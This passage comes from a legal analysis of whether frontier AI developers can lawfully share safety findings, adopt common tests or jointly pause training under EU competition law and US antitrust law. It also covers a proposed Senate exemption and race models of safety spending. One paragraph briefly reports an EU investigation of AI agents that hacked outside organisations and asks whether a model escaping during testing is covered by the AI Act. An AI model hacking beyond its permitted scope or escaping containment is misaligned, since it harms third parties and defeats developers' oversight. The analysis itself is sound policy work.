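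They conclude that these strategies should not raise serious competition concerns if companies structure them carefully. They generally advise companies to design an agreement so that it falls outside Article 101(1), or else to rely on the benefits that Article 101(3) recognises. Information exchange and standards together take up more of their legal analysis than any other subject. They also warn that an agreement that complies with Article 101 may still break other competition rules, such as those on mergers or abuse of a dominant position.

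Hua and Belfield mention the *Wouters* exception only in a footnote, as an alternative route, and point out that the facts of the case were different. Their caution made sense in 2021, when the best-known bodies to have used the exception successfully were a bar association and a sports body.

The law has since changed on several of these points. The Commission's 2023 Guidelines replaced its earlier guidance on information exchange and standards, and the Court's judgments since *Superleague* have changed who can rely on the exception and for what. Hua and Belfield's list of possible kinds of cooperation is still useful, but a company would need new legal advice on whether each is lawful.

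### Why a pause is the hardest case in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of Article 101(1), prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. But they treat some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. EU law is more flexible, at least in principle, because even a restriction by object can qualify for the exemption in Article 101(3).

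American courts have also been unsympathetic to safety arguments. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a Supreme Court case about an association of engineers that banned its members from competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Wouters*, by contrast, the European Court of Justice let a professional body restrict competition for a public-interest reason. The two cases differ less than they seem to, since a ban on competitive bidding is close to price-fixing and would probably be a restriction by object in the EU, and the *Wouters* exception does not cover such restrictions.

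Felstead's 2025 paper lists several ways developers could work together directly. They could test each other's models, tell each other about accidents and near misses, share safety methods or computing power, build models for use in safety tests, and write technical standards. They could also agree to pause development if a model proved too dangerous. Felstead thinks the pause may be the most valuable of these, but is also the most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

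Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that shows how a pause might work. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer stops work on the model and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once somebody finds a way to reduce the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

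The legal risk depends on what the developers promise and to whom. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a developer that stops alone may fall behind. If the developers promise one another to stop, a court could treat the promise as a limit on output and condemn it *per se*. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when a pause begins. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

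A pause is more likely to hold if the developers commit to it, check on each other and impose consequences on anyone who breaks it. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were. A court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is so great and would fall largely on people who are not customers, but Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court finding out.

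### Ways to make the law clearer

Felstead proposes several remedies, two of which build on existing statutes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge it under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about hacking threats.

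| Remedy | What AI developers would gain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines from the antitrust agencies | A public statement of which safety agreements the agencies accept | Customers and state authorities could still sue |
| A "business review" by the Justice Department | The Department's view of a particular plan | A review often takes months |
| A wider law on joint research | The rule of reason and lower damages | The present law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses |
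| An exemption like the one for cybersecurity | A defence against antitrust claims | Congress would have to pass it, and companies might abuse it |

The cybersecurity law offers a precedent. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that legal advice had made some companies reluctant to share information about threats. They announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle, but enough doubt remained that Congress legislated the following year. Just Security suggests that the statute may have changed little about what was legal, and mainly gave companies more certainty.

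In December 2024, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. On 23 February 2026, they asked for the public's views on new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The FTC asked about several subjects, including algorithmic pricing and data sharing.

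Several organisations used their replies to ask for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote specifically about AI safety and security. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), asked for safe harbours that depend on the type of cooperation and on market power. These safe harbours might suit start-ups better than the largest developers, but a pause would achieve little without the largest developers.

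The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security had seen no guidance on AI security when it wrote about the subject after senators introduced their bill on 23 July. Even if the agencies issue guidelines, these would not prevent a customer from suing, which is also a weakness of the Dutch authority's promise not to investigate.

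### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would go much further than guidelines. It covers the theft or distillation of models by companies from certain hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off. Companies could share information about these risks and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce them.

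Suppose four developers have models that are unusually good at hacking, and agree to hold them back for three months. Under the bill, the developers must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they need not wait for its approval. If a customer sues, the developers have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop them if the delay would probably increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

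Like the *Wouters* exception, the bill would not require the developers to show that their customers benefit. It is more generous than *Wouters* in two respects. It could protect a limit on output, which EU law would probably treat as a restriction by object, and it does not expressly require the developers to show that a shorter delay or a milder measure would have been insufficient. But it covers only risks that Congress has defined, whereas *Wouters* leaves the list of legitimate aims open.

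The notice to the Justice Department would be confidential. Confidentiality makes sense if the notice describes how to misuse a dangerous model, but customers and smaller competitors could not check the reasons for a delay. The bill bars companies from using the exchange of information to fix prices or divide up a market. It has no similar list for coordinated delays, so the main protection there is the rule about the companies' purpose.

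One of the bill's sponsors also proposed a similar exemption in a U.S. House of Representatives amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill.

### Objections to an exemption

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded to the companies' requests within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. New rules can make it harder to enter the market, and an exemption would then allow the companies already in it to stop competing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar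 reaction from the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

The carmakers' cartels give these suspicions some support, because the carmakers used their trade association to avoid competing on recycling. But the objection is stronger for some agreements than for others. Four developers that delay their best models may keep their customers on an older product for longer, and they save the cost of releasing a new one. Developers that warn each other about a security flaw gain much less at their customers' expense.

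Other sceptics think existing law already allows enough. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, makes a similar argument in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, which describes several existing routes to coordination with different degrees of protection. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about this and published their answers anonymously in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under present law. Another said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

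A third panellist objected to any approach that lets agencies or courts weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The panellist said that the engineers' case arguably forbids this, that the agencies are not qualified to do it, and that other social aims would soon be weighed in the same way. European critics say much the same about sustainability agreements. The panellist wanted guidance rather than an exemption passed by Congress, partly because agencies can easily amend or withdraw outdated guidance.

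Some critics prefer binding rules for AI. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, told ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies had failed and that Congress should legislate (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Felstead, who supports more cooperation, agrees that a law would be the cleanest solution. If a statute required every developer to stop when a model reached a certain level of danger, developers would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other.

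An American exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. If four American companies with customers in the EU delayed their models worldwide under the Senate bill, they would still have to justify the delay under EU law.

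## Which lessons carry over to agreements on AI risk, and which do not?

No court or authority appears to have applied Article 101 to AI safety cooperation, so this section applies existing judgments and guidelines to hypothetical agreements. A court could disagree with the resulting assessments. They suggest that developers could share incident reports and adopt common tests without needing the Wouters exception. A joint halt to training would probably be a restriction by object, which the exception does not cover.

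Suppose four developers make 90% of EU sales of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are considering three agreements:

- **Agreement A:** they give each other the results of their safety tests and reports of incidents.
- **Agreement B:** none of them releases a new model until it has passed a common set of safety tests.
- **Agreement C:** for six months, none of them trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

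Agreement C is less far-fetched than it was. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Any of them could slow down alone, but their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

### Does any AI rule already require these agreements?

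Developers' argument would be simplest if they were only carrying out a binding rule. The Commission lets timber importers agree to obey a precise treaty that a State has not enforced, and ACM treats agreements to obey national and EU sustainability rules similarly. Four texts might serve as such a rule for AI.

| Text | Position in late 2026 | Does it bind developers? | Is it precise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
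| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Yes | Fairly precise on incident reports, less so on tests, no rule on halts |
| Code of practice under the Act | Published in July 2025 | No, companies choose whether to sign | Mostly, on tests and reports |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | No, it binds States that ratify it, once five have done so | No |
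| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November 2026 | No | No |

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and protect the models from theft. Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei asked for had been EU law since August 2025. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to changes that streamline certain AI rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so developers should check the amended text.

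It is not yet clear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The question arises from the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act does not cover such escapes, developers who agreed on how to contain these models would be doing more than the law requires.

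The Act is a weak basis for an agreement even where its requirements are clear. The Commission's category covers only international treaties and ACM's only sustainability rules, which may not include rules on AI safety. Article 101(3) doesn't help either, because an agreement is not indispensable if the law already requires each firm to do the same thing on its own. The Act is more useful as evidence that protecting the public from dangerous models is a legitimate aim, which is the first part of the *Wouters* test.

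The code of practice fills in many of the details. A company that signs it has two to fifteen days to make its first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. But signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the AI convention. It obliges States to manage the risks of AI and to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Like a treaty that only obliges States to keep rivers clean, it does not specify what a company must do, and more ratifications would not change that.

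The Paris Call comes closest to agreement A. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents, including between AI companies, but promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models within their control, even during training, which each developer can do alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the Call lacks teeth.

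Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Call. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries and ten companies, and adds that others can still join. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company are on neither list, so the Call would not support an agreement among all the leading developers even if it were binding.

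### Sharing test results and incident reports

Whether agreement A restricts competition depends on what the developers tell each other. If one warns that a certain kind of request makes its released model explain how to attack a power grid, the others can check their own models for the same fault while learning almost nothing about its business. If it instead reports how well an unreleased model writes software and when that model will launch, the others can adjust their own plans. Regular exchanges of this second kind could help the four avoid competing hard on new models.

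The European Commission applies a similar test to databases of suppliers. It considers that such a database does not involve an exchange of commercially sensitive information as long as it does not reduce uncertainty about competitors' recent or future actions. Developers could meet this standard by sending their reports to an independent body, which would remove release dates and general capability scores before sharing them.

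Anonymity is harder to achieve among four developers than among forty. If the body reports that two of the four had the same fault, a developer that knows it was affected has only three candidates for the other. News coverage or a service outage may reveal which one it was. For faults that users could exploit immediately, the developers would have to accept the risk of being identified, because speed matters more. For routine test results, the body could wait to report until the models were on sale.

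An exchange limited in this way probably falls outside Article 101(1), so the developers would not need the exception. If it did affect competition, they would have a good case under Article 101(3), since users benefit directly from safer models. The AI Act requires reports to the AI Office and not to rivals, so it does not settle the matter.

### Common tests before release

Developers compete on the quality of their models and on how soon they release them, and Agreement B affects both. But it sets only a minimum, so each developer can test more thoroughly or release later. Each also decides for itself what to train and what to charge. The agreement therefore resembles the washing machine makers' floor more than the carmakers' ceiling, and an authority would probably have to assess its effects.

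The four developers are far above the 20% market share in the soft safe harbour, so they would have to meet its alternative condition on price and quality. If the tests cost them €20 million a year and they have 100 million users in the EU, the cost is only 20 cents a user each year. They would also have to show that waiting for the tests does not significantly reduce quality. A two-week delay might meet that condition, but a six-month delay probably would not.

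Developers may not be able to use this safe harbour, because it covers sustainability. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, states that it is the only soft safe harbour the EU has written for competitors' standards since 2004. That slightly overstates the case, because the European Commission's general guidance on technical standards offers similar protection, but only for standards that companies remain free not to follow. Agreement B binds the four developers. They could argue that their tests serve sustainability, since the Commission counts more resilient infrastructure among the benefits of sustainability agreements. That argument suits tests for hacking better than tests of whether people can still control a model.

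The greatest danger to competition is probably the effect on smaller developers. The tests cost each of the four developers €5 million, or about 20 cents a user if their users are evenly split. For a start-up with 100,000 users, the same tests would cost €50 a user. The four must therefore leave other developers free to release models without the tests, and they should not press cloud companies or business customers to refuse untested models. They could also offer cheaper tests for less capable models.

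If the agreement did restrict competition, the developers could probably satisfy Article 101(3). The European Commission accepts that an agreement may be indispensable where consumers lack the knowledge to judge whether its benefits outweigh its costs. This reasoning fits AI well because few users could tell whether a model might help somebody make a biological weapon. The argument would be weaker if developers were already adopting the same safeguards on their own. Constantin reports that, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators.

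The developers could fall back on the *Wouters* exception. Protecting the public from weapons and cyberattacks is not an economic aim, and the developers could show that their agreement is necessary by explaining that a label on a safer model would not protect people from attacks carried out with another model. But they would first have to persuade a court that ordinary competitors can use the exception.

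### A six-month halt to training

Article 101(1)(b) lists agreements that limit or control "technical development, or investment", and agreement C would limit both. The developers would stop making the products they hope will win each other's customers. In *Beef Industry* the plan was a restriction by object despite its time limit, and in *CD Tondela* the Court held that an aim that is neutral for competition cannot offset an anticompetitive one. The halt is therefore probably a restriction by object, even if the developers' concern about safety is sincere.

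Gan (2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*) suggests distinguishing agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The distinction helps less in the EU than in the United States, because the Treaty's prohibition lists agreements that limit technical development alongside those that limit production.

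The developers have some arguments that the halt differs from a simple cut in output. They would keep selling their existing models, could compete on price, speed and service, and could still train smaller models. The Court also requires an authority to consider the context, which here includes the developers' own warnings about catastrophe. But these facts also suggest how the developers might profit from the halt, since each would save the cost of a training run without fear of losing customers to the others.

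If a court treated the halt as a restriction by effect, the developers would have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not be enough. A fixed six-month halt might be hard to defend, because a halt that began only when a model failed a specific test and ended once the fault was corrected would restrict competition less. The scheme by Alaga and Schuett that Felstead discusses works this way. The developers would also have to account for companies outside the agreement, because the halt might not be suitable for its aim if a fifth developer kept training and took the lead with fewer precautions.

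The table gives the probable result for each agreement.

| Question | A: sharing results and incidents | B: common tests | C: six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it affect a parameter of competition? | Only if the reports reveal capabilities or plans | Yes, quality and release dates, but only by setting a minimum | Yes, technical development and investment |
| Does it implement binding law? | Partly, but the AI Act requires reports to the AI Office, not to rivals | Partly, but the Act does not list the tests | No |
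| Could the *Wouters* exception apply? | Probably not needed | Possibly, if ordinary competitors can use it | Probably not, as a restriction by object |
| Could Article 101(3) be met? | Probably | Probably, if outsiders stay free | Only if a court accepts an estimate of an uncertain risk |
| What would informal guidance add? | Clarity on what a report may contain | Clarity on the safe harbour and the treatment of outsiders | A view on a novel question, but no protection from lawsuits |

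### Could the Commission give them permission?

The EU cannot grant a waiver like the one Amodei wants from Washington, as Constantin reports, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Developers can still ask for an informal guidance letter, and all three agreements raise questions novel enough for one. For agreements A and B, a letter might remove most of the practical risk, much as one did for the port operators.

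A letter would be less useful for agreement C. APM Terminals waited about seven months for its answer on electric vehicles, which is longer than the halt would last. A letter also would not bind the courts, so customers could still sue over the delay.

A stronger instrument is Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets the Commission decide on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the public interest of the EU requires this. National courts may not contradict such a decision. The power is meant for exceptional cases, and companies cannot demand that the Commission use it. However important the aim, the Commission would also have to find either that the halt does not restrict competition or that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

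Political support exists, at least in general terms. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models in her September 2026 State of the Union address, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). But official encouragement does not take an agreement outside Article 101. The competition side of the Commission may also disagree. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a view close to the opposite of the usual case for a halt.

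### Does rivalry make AI less safe?

Developers who want to justify agreement B or C must show that they could not achieve the same safety by acting separately. Their best-known theoretical argument comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model.

Several developers race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the developers dislike losing to one another. If there is a disaster, everyone receives nothing.

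Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. The rival then expects about *s* − *d* from winning, against (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win, so it prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore cannot go above *d*/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

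A binding minimum safety level of 0.7 for both developers changes this result. The rival can no longer overtake by dropping below it, and the leader can raise its own level to 0.9. The chance of disaster falls to 10%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.45, so both would want to sign. These figures are invented and apply the model to a new case. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, by contrast, firms that care only about profit would not agree to a minimum high enough to improve their products. The results differ because a disaster also ruins the developers, whereas the paint makers lose nothing when a river is polluted.

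The model also bears on agreement A, because developers in it become less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and *e* is again 0.5. With four developers who know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 75%. If they all know everyone's capability, the chance averages 80%. With two developers, the figures are 50% and 67%. So in this model, an exchange that reveals who is ahead harms safety as well as competition, which is another reason to limit agreement A to faults and incidents.

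These results depend on strong assumptions: there is a single winner, each developer chooses its safety level once, precautions bring no commercial benefit, a disaster hurts all developers equally, and all of them understand the risk. If customers pay for safety, as Hua and Belfield think they partly do, competition may improve safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models developers advancing through several rounds, where those that ignore safety save a cost and move faster. In that model, when developers will behave safely depends on the circumstances.

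Other work disagrees about how developers would reason. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of being overtaken drives the race even though both sides would suffer from a catastrophe. Each side faces that risk whoever finishes first, so it does not affect the comparison. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that racing is always the better choice for each side. They accept that racing raises the risks, and argue that its benefits may be smaller than they look and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, a developer has a selfish reason to slow down alone, which makes it harder to show that an agreement is necessary.

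Gan's model gives some idea of how much one developer's restraint might achieve. In it, three developers divide their computing power between capability research, safety and customers during the period in which AI takes over AI research. In Gan's starting scenario, they spend half of it on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed the common rule that suits them best, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. If only one followed it, the others would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall by 18 percentage points to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

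A court might find this helpful on necessity, but the starting figures are assumptions. Gan also models a 25% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule cuts to about 4%. If the starting chance is below about 12%, the model no longer accounts for developers spending half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, though these do not assume that development goes ahead at full speed.

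Gan's results also suggest that agreement B might do less than its supporters expect, because common tests make each model safer but may not slow the race. When all developers have to raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

### A known cost and an unknown probability

If agreement C restricts competition by object, the developers can rely only on Article 101(3). They would have to show, among other things, that their users end up no worse off. Suppose the halt makes the four developers' 100 million EU users wait six months for better models, which costs them €20 each, or €2 billion in total. Suppose also that a serious accident would cost the same users €10,000 each, or €1,000 billion in total.

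Let *p* be the probability of the accident without the halt, and *r* the fraction of that probability the halt removes, for example because researchers use the time to find faults. The expected benefit to users is *r* × *p* × €1,000 billion. The table assumes that *r* is a quarter.

| Probability of the accident without a halt | Expected benefit to users (€ million) | Cost to users (€ million) | Balance (€ million) |
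|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25 | 2,000 | −1,975 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 2,000 | −1,750 |
| 0.8% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 2,000 | +500 |
| 10% | 25,000 | 2,000 | +23,000 |

The halt passes the test if the probability is above 0.8%. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 1%, and the outcome of the case would depend on which estimate was accepted. The estimates Gan collects are much higher, from the researchers' 5 to 10% to the scenario's 75%, but they concern outcomes far worse than a loss of €10,000 a person, over periods much longer than six months. The developers would need an estimate of the risk from the particular training runs they propose to postpone.

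The value of *r* is just as uncertain. If the halt only delays the accident by six months, *r* is close to zero and the agreement fails however likely the accident is. If the halt removes 1% of the risk, the probability of the accident has to be at least 20% for the agreement to pass.

Gan gives a formula for how a pause at the start of the period in which AI automates AI research would change the chance of catastrophe. Gan did not calculate the effect of a six-month pause, but under the formula it would reduce a 75% chance to about 57%, and a 25% chance to about 16%. On these figures, *r* is between a quarter and slightly more than a third. But Gan chose the rate at which safety research reduces the danger so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance from 75% to 40%, a figure that the scenario gives for a regime of government safety limits. The formula also assumes that developers resume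 with no more computing power than they had when they stopped, but they might keep buying chips during the pause and then train faster.

A larger loss creates the opposite problem. If the accident would kill all 100 million users and a court valued each life at €3 million, the loss would be €300 trillion. The halt would then pass if the probability of the accident were at least about 1 in 37,500. Nobody can reliably distinguish such a probability from zero. Developers could justify almost any delay by describing a bad enough disaster, so the condition that protects consumers would hardly limit what they could agree to.

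The European Commission requires benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable. Firms that claim to reduce water contamination, for example, have to explain how their agreement does this and estimate the reduction. AI developers could explain how a halt gives researchers more time, but they would struggle to estimate the benefit in a way that an authority could check. Since they bear the burden of proof, the uncertainty would count against them, as it did against the coal companies.

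Pollution is much easier to handle in this respect because an authority can use shadow prices, as ACM did in the coal case. People can dispute these prices, but their estimates don't usually differ by a factor of a thousand. Even if ACM had doubled all its prices, the benefits of closing the coal plants would still have been smaller than the cost.

The *Wouters* exception might suit an uncertain risk better, because its test does not expressly require a calculation of net benefits. A court could treat expert warnings about AI much as the Court treated the science on doping in *Meca-Medina*, although the scientists in that case had measurements. But the exception probably does not cover agreement C, which needs it most, because the halt restricts technical development so directly.

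### How AI risk differs from pollution

The paint makers' main difficulty was that nine-tenths of the benefit went to people who didn't buy their paint. AI developers may find this part of the test easier. A serious AI accident could affect nearly everyone, so if most people in the EU use AI models, users would receive most of the benefit of preventing it. AI users would then be like the electricity users in the coal case. Some risks are less evenly spread, though. An attack on hospitals would harm patients whether or not they used AI, and a model could cause damage in countries where the developer has no customers.

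Public targets are more of a problem. ACM relies on environmental goals, but no comparable EU target specifies what probability of an AI disaster is acceptable, or how much computing power developers may use. Without such a target, developers would be choosing the level of risk for everyone, which is close to what Don objected to in the coal case. The scenario behind Gan's figures includes a possible remedy, in which outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would set a cap. Developers could then argue that they were only helping to meet a public target, though a government able to enforce the cap would have less need for an agreement between them.

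It is also harder to check whether an AI agreement is working. An inspector can measure the solvent in a river before and after a phase-out, but the number of reported AI incidents might fall either because models had become safer or because developers had become less willing to report. If an agreement aims to prevent a disaster that has never happened, there is no earlier figure for comparison. Compliance may be easier to check than results, particularly for agreement C, since a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

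The small number of leading AI developers makes safety cooperation practical, and it would also make a cartel practical. Four companies can negotiate and monitor an agreement more easily than the hundreds of firms in some polluting industries. In the main case of Gan's model, two developers put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four or more reach the model's limit of 95%, so each additional rival may make restraint harder. But an agreement between four developers with 90% of the market leaves customers few alternatives, and each developer can easily work out what the others are doing.

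Perhaps the greatest difference concerns technical development. Environmental agreements usually aim to replace an old technology with a better one, and the carmakers broke the law because they agreed to hold progress back. Agreement B is closer to the environmental pattern, since developers have to make safer models to pass the tests. The purpose of agreement C, however, is to slow development. The four developers could strengthen their case by promising to use the idle computing power for safety research, which would at least redirect some technical development, but they would still be agreeing not to build the more capable models their users expect.
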